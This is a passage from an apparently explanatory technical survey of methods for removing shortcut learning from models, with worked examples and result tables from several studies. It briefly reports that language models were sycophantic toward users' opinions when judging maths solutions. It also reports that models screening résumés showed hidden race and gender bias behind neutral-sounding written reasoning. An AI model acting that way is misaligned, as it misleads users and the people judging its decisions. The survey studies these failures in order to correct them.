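- The optimal weight on the man's version is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for the woman's. The weighted average is 0.59 × 0.966 + 0.41 × 0.073 = 0.60.

If the original version always got 90% of the weight, the result would be 0.88 for a man and 0.16 for a woman with the same job description.

### Why equal weights keep the ranking but lose calibration

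The same calculation for other biographies shows how equal weights distort the probabilities.

| Ideal probability | Man's version | Woman's version | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.966 | 0.073 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.92 |

Both versions' probabilities rise with the ideal probability, so any average of them with fixed weights does too. An equally weighted average therefore ranks the biographies in the same order as the ideal predictor. AUROC depends only on this order, so in theory the average and the ideal predictor have the same AUROC.

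The probabilities themselves are wrong, however. Of the biographies that score 0.75, 95% belong to attorneys. The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's predicted probability and how often the outcome occurs. Miscalibration doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pick the 50 most likely attorneys, but someone who wants to refer all cases below 90% to a person would refer far too many.

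Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would give exactly 0.60 in the example, because the constants +2.94 and −2.94 cancel. The two constants cancel only when the shortcut is equally strong in both directions. Unlabelled data is enough to measure the difference between them, but not their individual values.

A value that seems neutral can still have a nonzero λ. In one of Matton and colleagues' tasks, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct after reading a user's opinion of it. In the training data, the sentence "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones. Its λ is therefore +2.94, the same as for a user who thinks the solution is correct. Using only the prediction for the "unsure" version gave an ECE of about 0.45, compared with 0.15 for averaging the predictions with equal weights.

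### Estimating the weights from the model

The optimal weights depend on the training data, which the model's user may not have. But a language model also assigns a probability to the text itself, by multiplying the probabilities of the text's successive tokens. If a model was trained on biographies in which most attorneys are men, a description of an attorney's work should be more probable with "he" than with "she". Matton and colleagues therefore weight each version in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to its text. In the worked example, the man's version should be about 1.4 times as probable as the woman's (0.59 / 0.41).

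These weights are optimal assuming that the model's text probabilities match the distribution of its training data, and that the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut, not because one is longer or less fluent.

Small violations can have large effects. Suppose the editor gives the woman a name to which the model assigns a tenth of the probability of the man's name. The man's version is then about 14 times as probable as the woman's and gets a weight of 0.94, which changes the prediction from 0.60 to 0.91. Errors like this can also change the ranking, which equal weights would have preserved.

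Matton and colleagues therefore propose Select-CTTA, which uses the likelihood-based weights only if they pass three checks. The checks need a batch of test inputs but no labels.

- **Strength of the shortcut.** The average difference in log-odds between the versions must be at least 0.5. In the worked example it is 5.9. Below 0.5, in theory, equal weights are within 0.5 log-odds of the optimum for every input, so there is little to gain from estimating the weights.
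- **Collapse.** No value of the shortcut may have a median weight above 0.8. If the editor used rare names for most of the women, this check would probably fail.
- **Agreement.** The weight on the man's version should rise as the job description looks more like an attorney's. The rank correlation between this weight and the average log-odds across versions must be at least 0.5.

If any check fails, the method uses equal weights. This is the safer choice because wrongly rejecting good weights only worsens calibration, while accepting bad ones can also harm the ranking. The researchers fixed the thresholds before running the checks and did not adjust them afterwards.

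### Results after fine-tuning

Matton and colleagues tested six open models on classifying the biographies and judging the maths solutions. The models came from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the maths training data, 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones came with the opinion that the solution was incorrect. A program swapped the opinions, and Claude Opus edited the biographies.

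The researchers fine-tuned each model in two ways. The model learned to predict every token, including the input text, in full-text training, and only the answer in label-only training. They then reversed the association between shortcut and label in the test data. For comparison, they trained models on data in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label. The figures are averages over the six models.

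| Training and task | AUROC, untreated | AUROC, Select-CTTA | AUROC, balanced training | ECE, untreated | ECE, Select-CTTA | ECE, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text, maths | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.894 | 0.152 | 0.132 |
| Full-text, occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.572 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Label-only, maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.893 | 0.155 | 0.066 |
| Label-only, occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.506 | 0.151 | 0.078 |

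The untreated models score far below 0.5 because they follow a shortcut whose association with the label is reversed in the test data. Any method that removes a shortcut looks best when the reversal is complete. When the shortcut was unrelated to the label in the test data, Select-CTTA still raised the AUROC of the full-text models from 0.563 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.747 to 0.924 on occupation. When the association was the same as in training, Select-CTTA lowered AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupation, so removing the shortcut would reduce performance if the correlation persists.

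The checks mostly led to the right choice of weights. After label-only training, the likelihood-based weights failed the checks for every model. This was the correct result, because label-only training doesn't train a model to estimate how probable different texts are. Using those weights anyway would have lowered AUROC on occupation from 0.945 to 0.814. After full-text training, the weights passed the checks for occupation and for some of the six models on maths. Using them for all six would have raised AUROC on maths from 0.725 to 0.745.

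The biography results come from a setting that favours the editor. The test data contained few male paralegals, so the researchers created most of them, and a matching number of female attorneys, by editing other biographies. By their counts, about 456 of the 582 biographies in the reversed test had already been through the same editing procedure before CTTA edited them again. Reversing its own changes may be easier for an editor than editing text that a person wrote.

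### Comparison with balanced training

On occupation, Select-CTTA ranked the biographies about as well as models trained on balanced data, and its AUROC varied slightly less with the association in the test data. After full-text training, its AUROC was 0.930 when the association was reversed and 0.921 when it matched the training data, while the balanced models scored 0.938 and 0.958. A predictor that ignores gender should score about the same on both, so the balanced models probably still relied on gender a little. But after label-only training, the balanced models were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.078 compared with 0.151 for Select-CTTA.

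On maths, the comparison depends on the type of training. After full-text training, Select-CTTA scored 0.725, against 0.688 for balanced training. Matton and colleagues suggest that the likelihood-based weights supply extra evidence about the label. If a model has learned that favourable opinions tend to follow good solutions, it gives more weight to the favourable version when the solution looks correct. This can explain only part of the gain, since averaging with equal weights already scored 0.700.

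Full-text training was also a poor choice for this task. Label-only training on the same balanced data reached 0.791, which no form of CTTA matched at this strength of correlation. Someone with balanced, labelled data could use label-only training instead, so 0.791 is the fairer standard for what retraining can achieve here.

Averaging fell short on maths after label-only training with a 95% correlation between opinion and label. Select-CTTA scored 0.676, probably because the models had learned less about judging solutions. It scored 0.783 when the training data had no correlation, and 0.796 with a 75% correlation, which is slightly above the 0.790 for balanced training. The theory assumes that a model learns everything the training data reveal about the relevant content, however strong the shortcut. In practice, a strong shortcut leaves little training pressure to learn the harder task,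 and averaging cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The pattern for occupation is less consistent. After label-only training, Select-CTTA scored lower with a 75% correlation (0.886) than with a 95% one (0.945). The researchers trained each model only once per setting, and their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test examples but not variation between training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

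Select-CTTA also has a practical problem on maths that AUROC doesn't show. After label-only training, it classified only 52.1% of solutions correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 6.4% for the untreated models and 71.5% for balanced training. This is probably largely because the three opinions are weighted equally, and two of them, "correct" and "unsure", push the prediction towards "correct". If the decomposition held exactly, the average would exceed 50% for every solution with an ideal probability above about 13%. A higher threshold would help, but choosing one requires some labelled examples or a good estimate of how many solutions are correct.

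### Results without fine-tuning

The researchers also tested the six models without any fine-tuning, so any shortcuts came from the models' original training. On maths, the models were strongly sycophantic, with an AUROC of 0.948 when the user's opinion tended to be right and 0.113 when it tended to be wrong. Select-CTTA chose equal weights for all six models. It raised the lower AUROC to 0.609 and reduced ECE from 0.704 to 0.152. This is good evidence that averaging also works on a shortcut that nobody planted, although an AUROC of 0.609 is still weak for judging solutions.

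On occupation, the gain was small, from 0.762 to 0.792, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.215. When gender was unrelated to occupation in the test data, AUROC was 0.789 without treatment and 0.792 with it. The untreated models relied little on gender in the first place. Reversing the association lowered their AUROC by only 0.05, so most of their errors must have had other causes.

Out-of-context prompting scored 0.552 on maths and 0.777 on occupation, so equal weights did somewhat better on both. Several differences between the methods could explain this, including that out-of-context prompting draws values at random and has the tested model do its own rewriting, which is hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

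### Calibration methods as an alternative

Some methods correct a model's predictions at test time without editing the inputs. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates a model's overall bias toward each class from a batch of inputs and subtracts it. In the form that Matton and colleagues tested, the correction is the same for every input, so it cannot change how the model ranks the inputs, and the AUROC of the full-text occupation models stayed at 0.271.

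Matton and colleagues also tried making a separate correction for each gender, which raised AUROC only to 0.550. Most of the women in the reversed test are attorneys, so the average prediction for women reflects their occupation as well as their gender, and subtracting it removes evidence that the classifier needs. When gender and occupation were unrelated in the test data, the same method reached 0.890.

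Contextual Calibration, an older method, instead measures the preference on inputs with no relevant content, such as "N/A". For a gender-specific version, the researchers wrote ten short biographies with no information about the person's work, each in a male and a female form. In theory, the model's log-odds on such a text should give λ directly when the classes are balanced. On the reversed occupation test, this gender-specific version scored 0.933 after full-text training, slightly above Select-CTTA's 0.930.

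That score is misleading, though. The same method scored 0.886 when gender was unrelated to occupation and 0.804 when the association matched the training data. This drop suggests that the method overcorrects and the model now treats being a woman as evidence for "attorney". This mistake raises the score on a reversed test. On maths, the corresponding method reached only 0.111. Any repair is therefore worth testing under more than one association between shortcut and label.

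### Requirements and limits

CTTA requires someone to know the shortcut and list its values. This is easy for a user's opinion or the order of four answers, but harder for the style of a text, which has no natural list of values. The method also needs the edited inputs and a prediction for every value.

Likelihood-based weights require the model's probabilities for the input tokens. Many commercial model APIs do not provide these, so their users would have to use equal weights. Equal weights still remove the shortcut's influence, but the averaged predictions may need recalibrating on labelled data.

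The decomposition also requires the shortcut and the relevant content to be independent given the label. Real biographies do not quite meet this condition, since gender remained partly predictable even from De-Arteaga and colleagues' cleaned texts. For example, if female attorneys work in family law more often than male attorneys do, a model may treat family law as a sign of gender and therefore of being a paralegal. Changing "she" to "he" leaves the mention of family law in both versions, so averaging their predictions does not remove that part of the model's reliance on gender.

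## Suppressing a shortcut inside the network at run time

Averaging over edited inputs does not remove indirect cues to gender, such as a mention of family law. If the network combines these cues into an internal signal for gender, changing that signal while the network runs could remove their influence too, without changing the input or the parameters.

### Finding the signal with paired inputs

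Each layer of a network passes its activations to the next. To find the activations that encode gender, a tester can run the man's and the woman's version of many biographies through the model, subtract one version's activations from the other's, and average the differences. This average is a direction, a combination of activations that changes with gender.

Using pairs keeps features that the edit leaves unchanged out of the direction. Suppose the activations are the sum of a gender part and an occupation part, and the tester compares unpaired biographies in which 95% of the men and 5% of the women are attorneys and the rest are paralegals. The average difference between men and women then contains the whole gender difference plus 90% of the difference between attorneys and paralegals, so removing it would also remove evidence about the job. With pairs, the occupation part cancels because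 both biographies have the same job. Anything else that the editor changes, such as formality, still ends up in the direction.

Let u be the direction scaled to length 1, and let ⟨h, u⟩ be the component of the activations h along it. Projecting out the direction sets this component to zero:

h′ = h − ⟨h, u⟩ u.

Affine editing sets it to a chosen value b instead, usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

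h′ = h + (b − ⟨h, u⟩) u.

If the component averages 7 for men and 3 for women, affine editing sets it to 5 for every biography, while projection sets it to 0, which may be far from the values the later layers normally receive. Both edits remove the difference between the two versions along u, but projection is more likely to disrupt the rest of the computation.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared this kind of edit with telling a model not to discriminate. Language models screened real IT résumés with names that signalled the candidate's race and gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

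In a simple setting, the warnings worked and the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning, which gave neutral-sounding justifications for the decisions.

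For the internal edit, the researchers used a separate set of short, artificial scenarios in which race and gender varied. At each layer, they took the difference between the groups' average activations, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They then used affine editing to set the activations' component along this direction to the midpoint between the groups' averages. They had first tried setting that component to zero, but this badly damaged some models, and Gemma-3, an open model, could no longer give valid answers.

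The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all, even though the directions came from artificial scenarios and the test used real résumés. The models still received the warnings, so the test compares warnings alone with warnings plus the edit. It also measures an average effect, so race could still help some candidates and harm others.

Ordinary performance, as measured by MMLU, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1 to 3.7% for Gemma-3. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

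Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the edit works on cues nobody has listed. They anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White university in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). This also produced a bias, and the edit greatly reduced it using the same race directions. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, so the bias alone would not prove that the models inferred race. The effect of the edit is better evidence, because the race directions came from data unrelated to these colleges.

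The warnings also failed on commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Most users of these models can't make internal edits because they can't access the activations.

### Projection compared with retraining a probe

A comparison on image models is less encouraging than the hiring results about whether one direction per concept is enough. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the output of frozen image encoders. They call the classifiers probes, although here the probes perform the actual task.

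In the first task, Square, the classifier predicts the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the second, CelebA-Blond, it predicts whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. In both tasks, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training images. The test images were balanced.

The researchers measure a correction by its Gain. They divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, for example blond men, and take the unweighted mean of the accuracies in all groups. If this mean is A before the correction and A′ after it, then

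Gain = 100 × (A′ − A) / (1 − A).

A correction that raises the mean from 60% to 80% closes half the distance to perfect accuracy, so its Gain is 50. A negative Gain means the correction made the classifier worse.

| Correction of the probe | Gain, Square | Gain, CelebA-Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the shortcut's direction and retrain the probe | 53.4 | 22.6 |
| Retrain the probe on counterfactual images | 84.7 | 70.6 |

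Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. They argue that a foundation model spreads a concept over several directions, so removing one leaves the concept available through the others. Training on counterfactual images can make the probe ignore the concept wherever the encoder represents it.

Suppose two activations both encode the person's sex, and each adds 2 to the log-odds of "blond" for a woman. Removing one reduces a frozen classifier's reliance on sex from 4 to 2. But later retraining the classifier on data with the same correlation can double its weight on the remaining activation, which brings the reliance back to 4.

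The projection in the table also includes retraining the probe, presumably on the same correlated images, so the comparison doesn't show how well projection would do if the probe stayed frozen. The researchers also did not test their explanation by removing more directions to see whether the gap closed. On Square, the encoder was a small network trained on the brightness and position values used to generate the images, so an explanation about foundation models may not apply there.

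The retrained probe also had the advantage that a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation selected its counterfactual training images. In practice, such a classifier may not exist. All four figures come from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 31 and 48. With a different classifier, the Gain from counterfactual retraining had a standard deviation of only about 2 across runs.

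P-ClArC, an older projection method that estimates the shortcut's direction from labelled examples, shows a similar pattern. Its Gain on Square was 56.2, compared with 80.1 for counterfactual retraining of the same type of classifier. On NICO++, where the classifier had to tell crocodiles from lizards and the shortcut was the natural setting, its Gain was −5.0, compared with 16.3 for retraining. Bender and colleagues suggest that projection suits small artefacts better than shortcuts that fill the whole background.

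These results are consistent with the hiring study. Karvonen and Marks edited the activations at every layer and trained nothing afterwards, so the model could not learn to use what remained. Their models also started with gaps of at most 12 points, while a classifier trained with a 98% correlation can depend on its shortcut for most of its answers.

### Silencing neurons in deepfake detectors

For some shortcuts, nobody can easily make paired inputs. A detector of fake faces may learn the traces that particular forgery programs leave, and then fail on fakes from other programs. Testing this with pairs would require the same fake with another program's traces. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, use labels instead. Their method, Neuron Activation Editing, works as follows:

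1. Train a linear probe to predict from the detector's features which program made each fake.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, to extract the strongest direction u from the probe's weights.
3. Choose a layer close to the output. For each neuron i feeding into it, let wᵢ be the neuron's outgoing weights, and let n be the direction in which the features change the decision from real to fake. The neuron's contribution to the decision is |wᵢ · n| / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖n‖), and its sensitivity to the forgery program is proportional to |wᵢ · u|.
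4. Select the neurons whose contribution is above the median and whose sensitivity is in the top quarter or so.
5. Multiply their activations by 1 − α whenever the detector runs. Setting α to 1, which silences them completely, worked best.

A probe shows only that the features encode the forgery program, so the researchers also tested whether the detector could be using that information. They kept only the part of the features along the probe's main directions. The detector still did well on the type of forgery it was trained on but collapsed on the others, as we would expect if these directions carried a shortcut.

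They then applied the method to four kinds of detector trained only on face reenactment, in which a program transfers one person's expressions to another's face. The table shows AUROC on two types of forgery absent from the training data.

| Detector | Edited faces, before | Edited faces, after | Synthetic faces, before | Synthetic faces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.377 | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.837 |
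| ResNet50 | 0.403 | 0.406 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.599 | 0.627 |
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.715 | 0.717 |

The jump from 0.377 to 0.907 is large, but no detector other than Xception showed a comparable one. The "edited faces" also all came from a single program, so this result covers only one detector and one kind of fake. When the researchers trained Xception on face swaps or synthetic faces instead, silencing neurons hardly changed its performance on unfamiliar forgeries.

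Wang and colleagues point out that the silenced neurons in ResNet50 lie on only one of two parallel paths, so the shortcut can still reach the output through the other. This doesn't explain the EfficientNet result, because the edited layer there sits just before the final pooling step, much like Xception's. The results may also be uneven because both scores depend only on the weights, so a neuron can rank high even if it is rarely active, and silencing it would then change little.

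The method lowered AUROC on familiar forgeries by at most 0.0006 for any detector. For comparison, the researchers trained detectors while suppressing updates along the probe's main directions. This raised ResNet50's AUROC on synthetic faces to 0.760, compared with 0.700 from silencing neurons, but Xception did better with silencing neurons.

### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

Silencing a neuron also removes any useful information it carries, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, at the neural networks conference ESANN 2026) presented a way to separate the features first.

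They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the layer just before the classifier's output. The autoencoder converts these activations into a longer list of values, one per unit, most of them near zero for any given image, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the units' values. The penalty encourages each unit to represent one feature.

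The researchers then compute each unit's correlation with the shortcut label on a small set of images labeled 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if it is absent. They zero out the 1% of units with the highest correlation, reconstruct the activations, and pass them to the original output layer. The sparse autoencoder needs training, but the classifier's parameters do not change.

The labelled images contain equal numbers from each combination of class and shortcut. Without this balance, units that represent the class would also correlate with the shortcut, and the method would mute them.

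One task was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in the ISIC dataset, where half of the benign images contain a coloured bandage but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, where 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, which for ISIC is malignant lesions with a bandage. Last-layer retraining refits the output layer on the labelled images.

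| Model and task | Untreated | Muting, 25 labels per group | Last-layer retraining, 25 | Muting, 200 labels per group | Last-layer retraining, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

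With 25 labels per group, muting beats retraining in three of the four cases, probably because it uses the labels only to choose units, while retraining has to fit a whole layer. The exception is AlexNet (an older, weaker network) on Waterbirds, where retraining is ahead with both 25 and 200 labels per group. With 200, retraining also overtakes muting for AlexNet on ISIC and roughly catches up for ResNet50. Muting also worked when the labelled images came from only one class. Using 25 benign images with bandages and 25 without, ResNet50 reached 74.3% on the worst group in ISIC.

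Average accuracy also rose, for example from 71.6% to 83.0% for ResNet50 on ISIC with 25 labels per group. But the test set had 100 images from each group, so the average does not reflect how common each group is. If bandages still indicated benign lesions when the model was in use, muting might lower accuracy, and these experiments would not detect that. The worst group had only 100 images, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

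Accuracy stayed roughly level until the researchers had muted more than 70% of the units, so users may not need to tune the percentage. This result also raises the question of how much the choice of units matters. Muting the same number of random units would help answer it, but the paper doesn't include that control.

Vision transformers allow a simpler method, because they can skip patches of an image. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) find groups of similar images and identify patches typical of a suspicious group. They then delete similar patches from new images before the model's main layers. This can remove a shortcut confined to a few patches, such as a bandage, but not one that affects the whole image, such as the view of an X-ray.

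### Editing the weights without training

*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paired inputs in much the same way but stores the correction in the model's weights. The method is training-free because it uses no gradient updates, but the edited model is no longer frozen.

The shortcut here is a tendency to use every piece of information in a maths problem. The researchers add an irrelevant condition to a problem, such as the price of a ticket that nobody buys, and keep 20 pairs in which the model solves the original but fails on the altered version. They extract two directions from these pairs. For the first, they feed the model the same written solution after each version of the problem and compare activations at the words whose predicted probabilities change most. For the second, they compare average activations over the model's own two solutions.

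They then find the neurons and attention heads (units that move information between words) that contribute most along these directions. If W is the matrix of a unit's output weights and d is the direction, the edited weights are

W′ = (I − d dᵀ) W,

where I is the identity matrix. The unit can then no longer contribute anything along d, whatever the input. Subtracting the same component from the unit's output at run time would have exactly the same effect, so the choice between the two is mainly practical.

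SWEET raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 percentage points on altered problems and 2 points on the originals across five open reasoning models and five maths benchmarks. The relative gap in accuracy between the two fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. Fu and colleagues also compared SWEET with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at run time. On altered problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 46.1% without either method, 52.7% with steering and 61.5% with SWEET. However, the same model's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic's original problems fell from 73.5% to 71.3% with SWEET.

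Each pair contrasts a problem the model solved with one it failed, so the directions may reflect general signs of a failing solution as well as the influence of irrelevant information. The researchers found that the behaviours they suppressed included overthinking, in which the model repeatedly doubts or abandons sound steps. Suppressing overthinking could help on any problem, which may be why accuracy on the original problems also rose on average.

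## Retraining with causal interventions

Retraining updates a model's parameters by gradient descent, using data or an objective chosen so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The methods differ in how they break the link between shortcut and label, how much of the model they change and what data they need. Below, f is the model and ℓ(f(x), y) is its loss on input x with label y. The loss is small when the model gives y a high probability.

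### Refitting the last layer on balanced groups

The mildest method changes only the last layer. The rest of the network, e, turns an input into activations, and the last layer, h, turns these into an answer. Last-layer retraining freezes e and chooses h to minimise

(1/G) Σ [mean of ℓ(h(e(x)), y) over group g],

where the sum runs over the G combinations of label and shortcut. In the earlier set of 100 attorneys and 100 paralegals, the ten people who don't fit the shortcut contribute 5% of an ordinary average. Here their two groups contribute half. A classifier that uses only gender is wrong about all ten, so its average error rises from 5% to 50%, and training no longer rewards it.

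This method requires enough examples in every group, each labelled with both the class and the shortcut. With only 25 images per group, it made one of Ahsan and colleagues' skin lesion classifiers worse. It also can't add features that the frozen part of the network never learned.

Weighting cannot balance a training set in which a group has no images. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that all 143 training images of enlarged hearts had the AP view and all 132 normal ones had the PA view. This left no normal AP images and no PA images of enlarged hearts. Their classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern and 39.6% on test images with the opposite one.

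Group distributionally robust optimisation, an older approach from 2019, minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. It needs the same group labels but usually retrains the whole network.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, refit the last layer without labels for the shortcut. Their idea is that if a model assigns examples from different classes to the same class, whatever those examples share may be a shortcut. The method works as follows:

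1. Take held-out examples on which the model is confident. For each class, collect those it correctly assigns to the class and those it wrongly assigns to it.
2. Learn a few directions in the activations that are enough, on their own, for the last layer to make these same predictions. A penalty keeps the projected activations close to the original ones.
3. Refit the last layer to minimise λ × L(full) / L(shortcut). L(full) is the loss when the layer receives all the activations, L(shortcut) is the loss when it receives only their projection onto the directions from step 2, and λ is a constant.

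The ratio is small when the layer does well given everything and badly given only the suspected shortcut. In the biographies, male attorneys have the same gender as the male paralegals whom the model mistakes for attorneys, so step 2 could find gender. But those paralegals might also do work that resembles an attorney's, and step 3 would then teach the model to ignore relevant evidence. The method also depends on the model's mistakes, so it would have little to learn from if the shortcut matched the label perfectly in the held-out data.

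### Adding edited copies to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation fills the missing groups with edits. It trains the model to minimise

Σ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ(s)), yᵢ),

where the sums run over all training examples i and all values s of the shortcut, and xᵢ(s) is example i with the shortcut set to s. The label stays the same in every version. This requires labelled examples and an editor, but no examples from the rare groups. The 200 biographies become 400, with 100 men and 100 women in each occupation.

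Editing removes fewer gender cues than balancing does, because it leaves indirect ones, such as mentions of family law, in place. Suppose that in both occupations, 40% of the women and 10% of the men mention family law. Among the 100 attorneys, 95 of them men, 11.5 mention it on average, compared with 38.5 of the 100 paralegals, 95 of them women. A mention of family law therefore favours "paralegal" by more than 3 to 1. Augmentation doesn't change this ratio, so the model can still learn the cue. In data balanced across the four groups, 25% of each occupation mention family law, so the mention no longer predicts occupation.

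Balancing has a different weakness here, because the model learns about female attorneys from only five people. Someone with enough examples in every group could use both methods.

### Penalising disagreement between versions

Augmentation rewards the right answer on both versions of a text, but the model can still treat them differently. If it gives "attorney" a probability of 99% for the man's version and 80% for the woman's, both answers are right and the losses are small (0.01 and 0.22), yet the log-odds differ by 3.2. An agreement penalty targets this difference directly. The objective becomes

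mean of ℓ(f(x), y) + β × mean of d(f(x(s)), f(x(s′))),

where d measures the disagreement, for example the squared difference in log-odds, and β sets how much it counts.

Only the first term uses labels, so the second can include pairs made from unlabelled texts. If the editor were perfect, a penalty of zero on every possible input would mean that the model satisfies counterfactual invariance, as defined by Veitch and colleagues. A model that makes the same prediction for every input also satisfies this condition, so a very large β can make the model useless.

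Without an editor, the penalty can instead compare the distributions of scores for male and female attorneys, and do the same for paralegals. This requires labels for the shortcut and is a weaker constraint than invariance.

### Training on random values

Some shortcuts have too many values to list, such as the names and everyday situations in a logic puzzle. Training can then draw a new value r at random for each example and minimise

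the mean of ℓ(f(x(r)), y) over examples and random draws.

Because r is chosen at random, it cannot predict the label. Retraining requires a labelled training set and a way to replace the feature, but not knowledge of which feature values went with which labels.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, apply this to language models that answer reasoning questions. They want the model to use a question's logical structure and ignore its "events", such as a husband setting an alarm. Their causal graph is

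E → X ← S → Y,

where E is the events, S the logical structure, X the text of the question, and Y the reasoning and answer. Events and structure both shape the text, but only structure determines the answer.

Gui and Ji write the ideal prediction as

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) P(s | X) P(e | X, s),

summed over all events e and structures s, and attribute the bias to the last factor. But that factor adds up to 1 over all events, so it drops out, and the formula doesn't explain the bias. A likelier explanation is that a model finds the structure hard to work out and guesses from the events instead. A second graph in the paper fits this better. It adds an unobserved variable, U, for the associations between events and answers that the model learned in its original training. Replacing the events cuts the path from U through them.

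The method, Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT), has five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini identifies the events in each training question and its worked solution, guided by two or three examples that people have corrected.
2. It replaces each event with a numbered placeholder. In causal questions, "husbands set the alarm" becomes "placeholder 1 = 1", and "husbands do not set the alarm" becomes "placeholder 1 = 0". A program checks the result and repeats the step until every event has been replaced consistently.
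3. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder.
4. The researchers fine-tune a small model on the converted questions, with as few as 100 examples.
5. When the model is in use, every new question goes through the same conversion before the model answers it.

The method assumes that GPT-4o-mini can identify events without being misled by the same associations. This is plausible because identifying events doesn't require determining how they are related.

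### Results on CLadder and PrOntoQA

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on two sets of yes-or-no questions. PrOntoQA tests deductions such as whether a tabby is furry, given a list of rules about cats and mammals. CLadder tests causal inference from stated probabilities. Each has three test sets: a commonsense set that uses familiar events, an anti-sense set that swaps events to make unlikely scenarios, and a nonsense set that uses random strings such as "xvua". The training questions were commonsense ones.

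The table shows accuracy in percent. "Answers" means the researchers trained the model only on the final answer, and "reasoning" means they also trained it on the worked solution. They did not fine-tune GPT-4o, but it reasoned step by step.

| Training | PrOntoQA, commonsense | PrOntoQA, anti-sense | PrOntoQA, nonsense | CLadder, commonsense | CLadder, anti-sense | CLadder, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
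| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary, 100 examples, answers | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 55.6 |
| CAPT, 100 examples, answers | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 | 67.2 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary, 100 examples, reasoning | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CAPT, 100 examples, reasoning | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary, 200 examples, reasoning | 100.0 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
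| CAPT, 200 examples, reasoning | 95.0 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Ordinary, 90% of the data, reasoning | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CAPT, 90% of the data, reasoning | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

The PrOntoQA results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model rely on a shortcut. Even after fine-tuning on 90% of the data, the model correctly answered every commonsense question but only 74% of the anti-sense ones. More data with the same correlation did not help, while CAPT raised accuracy on the anti-sense questions to 93%.

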